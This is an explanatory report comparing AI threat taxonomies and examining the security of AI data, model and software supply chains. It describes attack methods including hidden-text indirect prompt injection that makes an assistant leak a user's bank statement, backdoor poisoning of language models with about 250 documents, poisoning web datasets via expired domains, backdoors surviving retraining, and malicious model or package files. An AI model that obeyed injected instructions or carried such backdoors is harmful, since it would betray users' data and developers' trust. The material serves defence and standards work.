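MITRE's ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one step, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE took this structure from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, and many of the tactics are the same. *MITRE ATLAS*, a guide from the training site CyberDefenders, identifies two tactics that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers the kinds of access an attacker can get, from sending queries to a public service to holding the model's parameters. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model to practise on.

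ATLAS handles combined attacks better than a list of single labels, because an analyst is supposed to record several techniques in order. It also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of "technique maturity":

| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone has shown in research that the technique works |
| Demonstrated | It has worked in a security exercise or demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI |
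| Realized | A real attacker has used it in an actual incident |

The NIST index has no such grading, so a reader has to search the text to learn which attacks have occurred in the wild and which only in a laboratory. The maturity levels don't measure how often a technique is used, though. A technique that criminals use every day and one that an attacker has used once are both rated "realized".

An analyst can use a classification by steps to look for places where attacks overlap. In February, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques and drew the flow from one technique to the next. Its researchers were looking for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. If many attacks pass through the same step, a defender can stop them all there. A table of goals wouldn't reveal this overlap, because it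 may separate attacks that share a step.

ATLAS changes quickly. The figures for the October 2025 release come from MITRE. The November figures come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI that cites MITRE's change log, and the May 2026 figures come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Techniques and sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 112 |
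| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 140 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | about 101 | about 170 |

The number of techniques in ATLAS grew by about half in seven months. MITRE (2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that outsiders can now propose techniques and case studies more easily. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) reached release 2026.07.

Frequent updates keep the catalogue close to exhaustive but make its classifications less repeatable. The October 2025 release, for example, added a technique for corrupting an AI agent's memory. An analyst classifying such an attack would have had to use a more general technique in September, but would have used the new one in November. If a company then reported that attacks on agents' memory had risen from zero, the new entry might account for the whole rise. CyberDefenders advises people to cite the release they used.

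### OWASP's lists and ISO/IEC 27090

OWASP publishes short ranked lists for developers. Its 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications starts with prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure. It also includes "excessive agency", which means that a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires. A separate list for agentic applications, dated December 2025, starts with "agent goal hijack" and "tool misuse and exploitation". The lists are based largely on practitioners' judgement.

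By Howard and Longstaff's criteria, these are lists of terms, and their categories overlap, as they usually do in such lists. Prompt injection is a method, disclosure is a result and excessive agency is a design mistake, so one incident can involve all three. This overlap would be a serious defect in a system for counting incidents. It matters much less to a developer deciding what to check in the week before launch, because checking the same flaw under two headings takes only a little extra time.

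ISO/IEC 27090, from the international subcommittee on information security, is meant to guide organisations on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in 2025, and national bodies could ask for changes to its categories. A classification based on the draft might not match the final text.

### Two meanings of "model poisoning"

ETSI and NIST define "model poisoning" differently. This is more dangerous than an overlap between classes, which people usually notice, because two sides using the same term may believe they agree.

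| What the attacker does | ETSI | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adds mislabelled examples to the training data | Data set poisoning | Data poisoning |
| Sends a corrupted update in federated learning | Algorithm poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Tampers with the training code | Algorithm poisoning | Model poisoning, if a supplier's component is the route |
| Replaces the files of a deployed model | Model poisoning | No clear place |

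ETSI classifies a dishonest participant's interference in federated learning as an attack on the learning process. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as the standard example of model poisoning, because the participant directly controls part of the model's parameters. They note that most model poisoning attacks were designed for federated learning.

Replacing a deployed file has no clear place in NIST's taxonomy because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity. They also define model poisoning inconsistently. The glossary describes it as interference with the training process, while the main text describes it as an attempt to modify a trained model directly. An analyst could argue from the main text that swapping the file counts as model poisoning.

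It is even harder to classify an attack in which a participant in federated learning mislabels its own photographs and then trains honestly. The attack fits NIST's definition of data poisoning because the attacker controls only training data. But it also fits ETSI's explanation of algorithm poisoning, which starts from the danger that an attacker controls one participant's data set.

The difference matters in practice because the defences have little in common. The server's operator can look for suspicious updates from dishonest participants and exclude them, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker can design updates to pass. Protecting the model file from being swapped involves restricting who can write to the server and checking that the file hasn't changed. Suppose a hospital group that trains a model jointly with other hospitals asks its supplier for "protection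 against model poisoning". A supplier who uses ETSI's definition could install file checks, pass its own audit and leave the group exposed to a dishonest partner. The group could avoid this by describing the attack in its contract rather than naming it.

### One web page in every scheme

Suppose Maria asks an AI assistant that can read her email to summarise a web page about hotels. The page contains instructions, in white text on a white background, to find her latest bank statement and send its contents to an outside address. The assistant follows them.

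| Scheme | Where the case goes | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Generative AI, in use; resource control; privacy; indirect prompt injection (.015) and compromising connected resources (.039) | Two identifiers for one attack, and it violates integrity too |
| ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by exfiltration (getting data out) through the agent's tools | No single class for the whole attack |
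| OWASP, language-model list | Prompt injection | Also information disclosure and perhaps excessive agency |
| OWASP, agentic list | Agent goal hijack | Also tool misuse |
| ETSI, problem statement | Input attack | ETSI lists input attacks under integrity, but the harm is a loss of confidentiality |
| ETSI, threat tree | Masquerade and unauthorised access | No link shows that one led to the other |

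NIST's taxonomy describes the case most precisely. Vassilev and colleagues mention attacks much like this one, in which an injected instruction makes a model send a user's private data to an address the attacker controls. They also discuss using hidden text to conceal an injection. The identifier .015 stands for the method and .039 for the effect. If the hidden text had instead made the assistant ask Maria for her name and pass on her answer, the second identifier would have been .036, "leaking information from user interactions". Vassilev and colleagues describe some attacks as a blend of integrity and privacy violations, and this is plausibly one, since the assistant had to stop doing what Maria asked before it could leak anything.

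ATLAS best fits an investigator who wants to know what happened first. But the number of entries depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. Two analysts who agree about every fact may still differ, with one recording two techniques and the other recording four, including separate entries for preparing the page and concealing the text.

OWASP's lists classify the case in a way that suits someone who has to prevent it. If Maria's assistant didn't need access to her mailbox to summarise a page, the developer can see from the heading "excessive agency" that this access should be removed. NIST's goals and ATLAS's steps point to this fix less directly, because both describe the attacker's side. But an analyst who has to record the case in a database under a single OWASP heading could reasonably choose any of the three.

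ETSI's problem statement has no entry for prompt injection, so an analyst has to use the nearest class. ETSI defines an input attack as one in which the attacker modifies the input and "the AI system simply behaves as it should". In a sense this describes an assistant well, since it follows instructions even when it shouldn't. But ETSI's examples are altered pixels and traffic signs that produce a wrong answer. The confidentiality problems it lists for deployed systems concern the training data and the model, not a user's bank statement. The threat tree in ETSI's specification fits a little better, because the hidden text masquerades as an instruction from Maria and the attacker gains access to data without authorisation.

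The schemes that now cover language models agree more than the table may suggest. NIST, ATLAS and OWASP's language-model list all include prompt injection as a category and recognise its indirect form. They disagree mainly about whether the leak belongs to the same class or a separate one.

### How to measure agreement

To test whether a taxonomy is repeatable, at least two analysts have to classify the same set of cases independently. The share of cases on which they agree is a natural first measure, but it overstates repeatability because they would agree on some cases by chance.

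Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

ETSI mentions Cohen's kappa in its specification as a way to compare two AI classifiers. The same calculation can measure how well two analysts agree when they apply a threat taxonomy. Kappa is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more often than expected by chance.

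Suppose Anna and Ben each classify the same 100 incidents by the attacker's main goal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Ben: privacy | Ben: integrity | Ben: availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: privacy | 45 | 7 | 8 | 60 |
| Anna: integrity | 2 | 13 | 5 | 20 |
| Anna: availability | 3 | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 13 + 12 = 70 incidents, so $p_o = 0.70$. To find $p_e$, suppose each had assigned labels at random but as often as in the table. Both would then have chosen "privacy" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of cases, "integrity" in 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% and "availability" in another 5%. That makes $p_e = 0.40$, and

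$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.5$$

Anna and Ben achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance. The table shows that Anna chose "privacy" for 15 incidents that Ben put elsewhere, while Ben chose it for only five that Anna put elsewhere. The people who maintain the taxonomy should therefore look at the definition of privacy first.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each class is. If two analysts each call 90% of incidents prompt injection and agree on 90% of all cases, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only about 0.44. They agree more often than Anna and Ben but get a lower score. Anyone running a test should therefore include enough cases of every class and publish the whole table.

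Cohen's kappa also assumes that each case goes into exactly one class, but analysts who use NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS may assign several. One remedy is to ask a yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is this a privacy attack?", and calculate a separate kappa for each question.

Comparing two schemes differs from comparing two analysts because the schemes have different labels, but they can still be compared by how they group cases. For example, the cases might be a corrupted update in federated learning, tampered training code from a supplier, and a swapped model file. ETSI groups the first two and separates the third. An analyst who accepts the wider reading of NIST's definition would group all three. Of the three possible pairs, the two schemes agree on only one, the update and the training code. Because this comparison does not depend on labels, it would reveal a disagreement even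 if both bodies used the same words.

ETSI publishes no kappa value for its ontology, and Vassilev and colleagues report no test of whether different analysts get the same results with theirs. People do apply such schemes on a large scale. The AI company Anthropic, for example, mapped the behaviour of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse to MITRE's ATT&CK. This shows that a team can use a scheme, but testing whether the results are repeatable would require a second team to map the same account summaries independently. That test would take much less work than writing the taxonomy. A few dozen incident descriptions and analysts from several organisations would be enough to find the worst definitions.

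### One taxonomy or several

The case for a single taxonomy is that people need to pool information about attacks. If a bank reports an attack as "goal hijack", a hospital reports one as "indirect prompt injection" and a ministry reports one as an "input attack", nobody can tell from the labels that all three suffered the same kind of attack. Howard and Longstaff tried to solve this problem in 1998.

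The history of incident taxonomies suggests that a single scheme is hard to achieve. ENISA's *Reference Incident Classification Taxonomy* (2018) still described several competing schemes, including a "common taxonomy" for police and incident response teams and a 2003 taxonomy that had already led to an adapted version. *Types of incidents and taxonomies in the wild mapped to mkII*, from CESNET, the operator of the Czech academic network, criticises rigid taxonomies for becoming outdated as new kinds of incident appear, citing Howard and Longstaff's as an example.

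Users also need different things from a taxonomy. Developers need to know what to fix, investigators need the order of events, and regulators need numbers they can compare from year to year. A scheme detailed enough for investigators would change too often for regulators. Anthropic expects that shared frameworks will have to evolve as fast as the attacks they describe, which is reasonable for a catalogue of techniques but would make statistics from different years impossible to compare.

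As a workable compromise, Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy* strongly advises incident response teams to use only the main categories when they exchange information, because subcategories cause confusion between organisations. Each team can still use the subcategories internally if it thinks the extra work worthwhile. CESNET adds that trend reports don't need fine divisions, and that teams usually send more detailed information along with the label. Howard and Longstaff similarly defined a small set of general terms and left people free to use their own, more specific terms within them.

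For AI, the shared part could be three questions taken mostly from NIST's taxonomy: what did the attacker control, at what stage, and what was lost? In Maria's case, the attacker controlled a web page while the system was in use, and her email lost its confidentiality. An analyst could answer these questions after using any of the schemes in the table. The questions would also remove much of the confusion over model poisoning, because the answers for an attack on one participant's update during training would differ from those for an attack on the model file after deployment, whatever each body calls them. Some disputes would remain, such as where a loss of integrity becomes a loss of availability.

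Someone has to maintain this arrangement by recording how each detailed class translates into the shared answers and checking the translation whenever a scheme changes, which for ATLAS now means every month. MITRE, NIST and OWASP could reduce this work by including the three answers in each entry they publish.

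## Securing the supply of data, models and software

In many attacks on AI systems, the attacker tampers with training data, a pre-trained model or a software package that the developer gets from elsewhere, and never touches the developer's own computers. An AI product depends on all three of these supply chains, and each differs in some way from that of ordinary software.

| Chain | What the developer receives | How it differs from ordinary software |
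|---|---|---|
| Data | Text, images, sensor readings, labels | There may be millions of suppliers, most of whom don't know they are suppliers, and no specification describes a correct item |
| Pre-trained models | An architecture and its parameters | Nobody can read parameters the way a programmer reads code |
| Code | Libraries, training scripts, compilers | Much the same, except that a model file can also contain code |

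A buyer of ordinary software can sometimes get the source code, compile it and compare the result with the program the seller delivered. A company that downloads a large language model can't check it this way. Even if it had all the training data, it would have to repeat the training.

ETSI's 2021 report, GR SAI 002, deals mainly with the data supply chain. It notes that a developer who builds on a pre-trained model also takes on that model's supply chain, but it leaves the security of models largely to other documents. Its scope statement excludes data theft, and the report is mostly about integrity, even though the same statement includes examining standards for the "integrity and confidentiality" of shared data.

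### From the source to the model

Developers get data from cameras, phones, medical devices, log files, trading platforms and the open web. They also buy data, receive it from customers or generate it artificially, sometimes with another model. In its problem statement, ETSI traces the data through a series of stages and identifies an opportunity for attack at each one.

| Step | What happens | Where an attacker can get in |
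|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The developer collects or buys data | Adding malicious items is easiest here, through an untrusted source or a manipulated sensor |
| Storage | Many firms put the data in a cloud service | The data cross more networks and the firm sees less, though a big provider is usually more secure than a firm's own storage |
| Curation | Staff or contractors clean, convert, merge and label the data | This work requires access to the raw data and labels, so it offers the most opportunity for harmful changes |
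| Training and testing | The developer trains on most of the data and tests on the rest | Tampering takes effect, and the test data need the same protection as the training data |
| Deployment | The developer monitors the model and retrains it | Data from monitoring become another source |

An attacker who can only contribute data can inject new items. One with access to the labels can change them, and one with full access can alter the items themselves. ETSI also mentions an attack by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that degrades a model by changing only the order in which it receives the training examples.

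In 2021 ETSI knew of no published case in which a compromised data supply chain had done substantial harm. It added, reasonably, that a competent attacker with a narrow target would be hard to notice. In the most worrying experiment it cited, researchers added malicious records to a medical data set used to set doses of an anticoagulant. A fairly small number of these records caused a large change in dose for more than half of the patients.

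### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file of any size into a short string, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and a change to one pixel gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the maintainer of a data set $x$ publishes $h = H(x)$, a user who downloads $x'$ can check whether

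$$H(x') = h$$

If the hash of a downloaded file matches the published hash, the user has the same file that the maintainer hashed. But an attacker who can replace the file on a server can often also replace the hash displayed next to it.

A digital signature deals with that problem. The maintainer keeps a secret key $sk$, publishes a matching public key $pk$, and signs the hash:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{sk}(h)$$

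Only someone with the secret key can produce $s$, but anyone can check it against $h$ with the public key. A valid signature therefore shows that a holder of the secret key approved this hash. The user still has to confirm whose key it is, either by checking with the owner or by relying on a third party that vouches for keys.

A provenance record lists statements about an item's history, such as which clinic took a picture and when, which contractor labelled it, and which program resized it. If the people who make the statements sign them, a reader can tell who made each one and that nobody has changed it since, but still has to trust the signers to have told the truth.

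Signing a million images one by one would be slow, so ETSI suggests a hash tree. The maintainer hashes every image, then hashes the hashes in pairs, $h_{12} = H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)$, until one "root" hash remains, and signs only that one. A user checking one image needs about 20 other hashes, because $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 20$.

ETSI wants developers to protect much more than the data in this way. Its list includes the exact preprocessing steps, the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, the initial and final parameters, the test results, and the random seeds, which are the numbers that determine a program's "random" choices. A checker who knows the seed can work out the order the examples should have had, and so detect the reordering attack, which hashes of the individual items would not reveal.

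Verifying the whole chain requires running the training again. For less critical systems, ETSI proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the developer stores intermediate parameter values and the checker repeats only some of the steps. It warns that a strong attacker would probably escape detection. For example, if an attacker tampers with one of 100,000 training steps and the checker repeats 100 at random, the check misses the tampering 99.9% of the time.

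### A poisoned photograph with a valid signature

Suppose a company sells a data set of 10,000 photographs of damaged cars, labelled "repairable" or "total loss". Insurers use it to train models that settle claims. A dishonest contractor adds a small blue dot to 50 photographs of lightly damaged cars and labels them "total loss". He hopes to sell the trick to fraudsters, who could then claim for a total loss just by adding a blue dot to their own photographs.

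| Day | What happens | Result of the integrity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The contractor delivers the labelled photographs | None, because nobody has hashed anything yet |
| Tuesday | The company hashes all 10,000 and signs the root hash | The signature also covers the 50 poisoned photographs |
| Wednesday | An insurer downloads the data set | All hashes match and the signature is valid |
| Thursday | The insurer reads the provenance record | The record correctly names the contractor and the date |
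| Friday | An outsider replaces one photograph on the server | The next download fails the check |

An insurer can check a company's signature to confirm that it received what the company signed. But a hash only detects changes made after it was computed, so it would catch an outsider who altered the data later but not a contractor who altered it beforehand.

If the photographers had hashed the pictures as they took them, comparing hashes would have shown that the pictures with added dots had been changed. But this wouldn't have helped if the contractor had photographed a real car with a real blue sticker on it, because the picture would already have been poisoned when it was first hashed.

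Once someone notices the fraud, the company can use the provenance record to find everything the contractor handled, remove it and retrain, instead of throwing away the whole data set. ETSI also describes a preventive use, in which the developer groups the data by source, compares the groups and discards any source whose data look anomalous.

### Part of a data set for $60

Hashes help if the data change between collection and training. This can happen with data sets that are only lists of web addresses, such as the image collection LAION-400M, because an attacker can buy expired domains on the list.

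Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker who spent $60 a year on expired domains could control at least 0.01% of the images in any of the ten data sets they studied. One of the ten, COYO-700M, was released during their study. Its makers had taken almost a year to collect the image addresses, so on the day of release 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total.

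To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought several expired domains for each one and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no images from the domains. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model put a chosen image into the class they wanted in 60% of attempts. Attempts to make a filter flag a harmless image as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

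Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. In one data set they found a single suspicious domain, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

Researchers proposed that maintainers of image data sets publish a hash of every image, and the maintainers of six data sets did so. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the images still online, even though a hash also changes when a website merely resizes a picture. Hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but attackers can design poisoned images that pass the check.

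Hashes offer no protection against the second attack in the same study. Wikipedia published copies of itself twice a month and processed the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could insert text shortly before an article was copied. The text would stay in the official copy even if an editor removed it from the site an hour later, and checking the hash would only confirm that a user had the official copy. The study cautiously estimates that 6.5% of English articles could have been poisoned this way, but expects blocks on suspicious accounts to keep a real attacker well below that. If Wikipedia waited a day and then applied trusted editors' corrections to the copy, it would remove about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% after five minutes.

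The proposed hashes also depend on the maintainer's original list being clean, an assumption that Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. The contractor with the blue dots violates this assumption.

### 250 documents

Larger models were once thought to be harder to poison. Researchers usually described an attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker who needs a fixed share has to write more documents.

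Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each combination, for 72 in total.

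Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears. The researchers measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became after the trigger, on a scale where an increase of more than 50 means visibly damaged text.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase at the end of training exceeded 200. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

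The difference from the older assumption is large. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average. If an attack needed 0.1% of the training data, the number of documents for the largest model would be

$$\frac{0.001 \times 260{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 155{,}000$$

That is about 600 times as many as the attack needed. Even a rule that limited data from unverified sources to 0.1% of the total would not stop this attack.

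Souly and colleagues also continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. The same happened when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the Llama model.

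The result is limited because the backdoors were simple and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. The researchers also didn't put their poisoned base models through the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

### Does more clean data help?

Later experiments support the main point but suggest that "near-constant" has exceptions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer in German when the user was called Michael. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, needed about 50,000 poisoned examples to learn this when trained on them alone. When mixed with 97,500 clean examples, 2,500 poisoned ones were enough for a 92% success rate, though in a single run. The clean examples probably taught the model when *not* to answer in German, which made the backdoor more precise.

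Too much clean data weakened the effect again. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. The researchers link the decline to the number of poisoned examples in a batch, the group of examples the model processes before each parameter update. At a batch size of 128, 500 poisoned examples average one per batch in a set of 64,000, but in a larger set many batches contain none.

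Poison that doesn't depend on a trigger may behave differently. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that uses posts in public discussions to make a model prefer one of two named entities. Without poison, a small model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted entity 55.3% of the time. That figure rose by 18.6 percentage points when 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, by 9.5 points at 0.01% and by 3.0 points at 0.001%. Dilution weakened the attack, but slowly, since a hundredth of the poison still had about a sixth of the effect. One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary text also discusses the two entities and pulls the model the other way, whereas a made-up trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned text.

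*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) treats data poisoning mathematically. The reference to "regime-dependent" scaling in its subtitle suggests that developers won't be able to use a single formula to calculate how much clean data is enough.

The size of a data set is not a security control, and standards should limit unverified data by the number of documents per source instead of by a percentage of the total. An attacker can still get around this limit by posing as several sources.

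The same problem exists after training, when a model looks up documents to answer questions. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an attack called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per question. Having a large collection gives little protection if the search engine picks those five.

### Why filters miss some of the poison

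If dilution doesn't remove the poison, developers have to find it. ETSI describes two ways to do so before training. One is to discard outliers, items that look unlike trusted data. The other, called "reject on negative impact", measures how much an item $z$ harms the accuracy of a model trained on a data set $D$:

$$\Delta(z) = \text{acc}(D) - \text{acc}(D \cup \{z\})$$

If $\Delta(z)$ is above a set limit, the developer rejects the item.

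The second method is suited to defending against attacks that try to ruin a model, such as the spam that made Blaine Nelson's filter block legitimate mail. It defends poorly against backdoors, because a good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs unchanged. Souly and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models still behaved normally without the trigger, so $\Delta(z)$ for their poisoned examples would have been close to zero. The method also requires the developer to train at least two models to judge an item, which nobody can do for billions of web pages.

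Outlier filters rely on a claim in ETSI's report that poisoned data has to lie outside the range of typical inputs to have much effect. The claim holds for several hundred random tokens, which a simple filter might well catch. It looks weaker for propaganda in a discussion forum, which resembles any other post. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to produce its poisoned documents, and text from a good language model probably won't stand out either.

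ETSI also considers federated learning, where the data stay with their owners. This can limit the share of data that one attacker controls, but nobody can inspect another participant's data.

### Inherited backdoors

A company that fine-tunes a pre-trained model inherits whatever the model learned before. ETSI gives the example of a compromised language model that prepares text for an email classifier. Even if the company trained the classifier on flawless data, malicious emails still get past its phishing filter.

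ETSI's main relevant advice is to regularly fine-tune or retrain models on trusted data. Evidence is mixed on whether this removes backdoors.

| Experiment | What happened after further clean training |
|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, language switching | The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in |
| *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* | About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, and less than 15% in models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters |
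| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Backdoors survived in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters |

The last experiment comes closest to what developers do. The researchers trained three models from scratch on poisoned web text, then put them through a full course of clean training with example answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning. All of this later training was aimed at producing an agent that types commands into a computer. The experiment fills a gap left by Souly's group, although the researchers made only one run at each of the lowest poisoning rates.

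Further training can even be part of the attack. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in pre-trained vision models that becomes active only when the victim fine-tunes them. The architectural backdoors of Bober-Irizar's group survived complete retraining because they were never in the parameters. Fine-tuning on trusted data is still worthwhile, but a supplier can't offer it as proof that a model is clean. That would require tests for hidden backdoors, which also have problems.

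### Model files, signatures and packages

A model file can run harmful code on a user's computer as soon as it is opened, even if the model is never used. Many developers have shared models in Python's "pickle" format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call any function, including one that deletes files or steals passwords. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's weights and a description of their layout, which prevents the file from running code, but the weights can still contain a backdoor.

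Signing a model works like signing a data set. The publisher hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes and signs the list. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. A signature would have been useful to users of Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were running code on the company's servers. An intruder with enough access could replace a model and the hash displayed beside it, but couldn't forge the signature of a publisher who keeps the secret key elsewhere. Like the signature on the car photographs, the model's signature would still be valid if the publisher's own training data were poisoned.

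In December 2022, someone attacked the software supply chain of PyTorch, one of the most widely used machine-learning libraries. PyTorch's nightly test version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept on their own server. The attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to Python's public package index, and the standard installer gave priority to the public one. People who used that installer to get the test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the malicious package. When a program loaded it, the package collected files from the computer, including secret login keys, and sent them to the attacker.

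The attacker supplied a package with the name the installer was looking for, and didn't need to break into PyTorch. The installer would have rejected the substitute if it had checked the package against a recorded hash. Both the attack and this defence are ordinary in software security, which supports ETSI's view that standard security practice covers much of the AI supply chain.

### Bills of materials

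After such an incident, a company has to find out quickly whether any of its products contain the bad component. A software bill of materials lists every component of a product, with its supplier, its version and often its hash. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats, and both can now describe models and data sets as well as code. For the insurer's claims model, the list might contain PyTorch, a pre-trained vision model and the car photographs. If somebody discovers the blue dots, every insurer with such a list can check whether it used those photographs.

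A bill of materials works less well as the data get larger. An entry such as "English Wikipedia, 1 June 2022" accurately identifies one file, but that file contains the work of thousands of editors. To find out who wrote a particular sentence, the developer would also need the page history. A bill of materials is also limited to what the supplier knows. If the makers of a pre-trained model never disclosed their training data, a company that builds on the model can only list that data as "unknown".

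ETSI has started to address this subject with *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Traceability of AI Models*, published in February 2024, and a compendium on software bills of materials, published in May 2025 (ETSI, 2025). These publications show that standards writers are interested, but they are weaker evidence that suppliers are. Suppliers have a reason to keep their bills of materials short, because competitors could learn from a complete one how a product was built.

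### The gap in the standards

In 2021, ETSI found no law, policy or standard specifically about the security of AI data supply chains. Existing laws mainly protect privacy. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires security but leaves companies to decide how to provide it and to make sure that their suppliers provide it too. ETSI also noted that people could use privacy rights as a means of attack. Without breaking any rule, a group could organise many requests to delete records from a data set at once. The remaining data might then no longer represent the population, and a model trained on them could become unreliable.

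ETSI thought the lack of special rules was "not necessarily a bad thing", because general security practice deals with many of the threats. It still saw value in guidance written for AI, but advised against naming particular technologies in it because they change quickly. It listed principles instead: hash checks, retraining with trusted data, good general security, logging at every stage and ordinary supply-chain management.

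The January 2025 reissue, TR 104 048, has almost the same scope statement. ETSI added an opening sentence saying that the document addresses security problems arising from data supply chains, but left the rest unchanged, including the focus on data over models and the exclusion of theft. Souly's group published its findings nine months later, too late to be considered in the reissue.

Three months after the reissue, ETSI made "Secure the supply chain" one of the principles in its baseline requirements. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), a regulation proposed on 20 January, would cover the supply chains of digital technology in general. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) followed in February. Member states adopted the toolbox together with the Commission and ENISA. Among other things, it recommends that member states reduce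 their dependence on high-risk suppliers. This makes sense for network equipment, where a government can name the supplier, but is hard to apply to a web page that anyone can edit.

*Trusted data transactions* (2026), a draft European Standard from the Slovenian standards body, Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo, contains requirements for trustworthy exchanges of data. According to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches data quality metrics framework standard*, another ETSI report defines 18 measures of data quality and gives formulas for calculating them.

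Quality measures are useful against careless suppliers, but a high percentage of correct labels can hide deliberate tampering. The 50 wrong labels out of 10,000 in the car data set give the contractor his backdoor, yet 99.5% of the labels are still correct, which would satisfy most buyers. To protect against him, a buyer has to ask who could change the data before the company signed them and whether anyone checked that person's work.

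## What a security test of an AI system can show

A buyer who can't find out who handled a model's training data can still test the finished model. The usefulness of the result depends on the kind of test, because engineers use "testing" for at least four activities. Suppose a car park operator buys a camera system that reads number plates and charges the owners, and some drivers want it to misread their plates.

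| Activity | What happens | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring accuracy | The supplier runs the model on 10,000 photographs held back from training | The model reads ordinary plates well |
| Adversarial testing | A tester alters plates or photographs and looks for misreadings | This tester found nothing with these methods in the time available |
| Formal verification | A program proves a statement about the model, such as "no change to this photograph below a certain size alters the reading" | The statement holds for every case it covers |
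| Checking conformity | An auditor compares the product and the supplier's records with a document | The supplier did what the document requires |

A good result in an accuracy test, an audit or an adversarial test is little evidence of how a system would do in the other two. A system that reads 99.9% of ordinary license plates correctly may still misread every plate with a certain sticker. An auditor may confirm that the supplier carried out an adversarial test without checking the result. A single misread plate in an adversarial test proves that the system has a weakness, but the system may still have one even if it reads every plate correctly in a test of any size.

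### What ETSI's testing report covers

ETSI's group never finished GR SAI 003, its report on testing. Cadzow, in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), still listed it as a draft in February 2024. The new committee planned to complete it with MTS, ETSI's committee on methods for testing and specification. ETSI published the result that July as TR 104 066, *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024).

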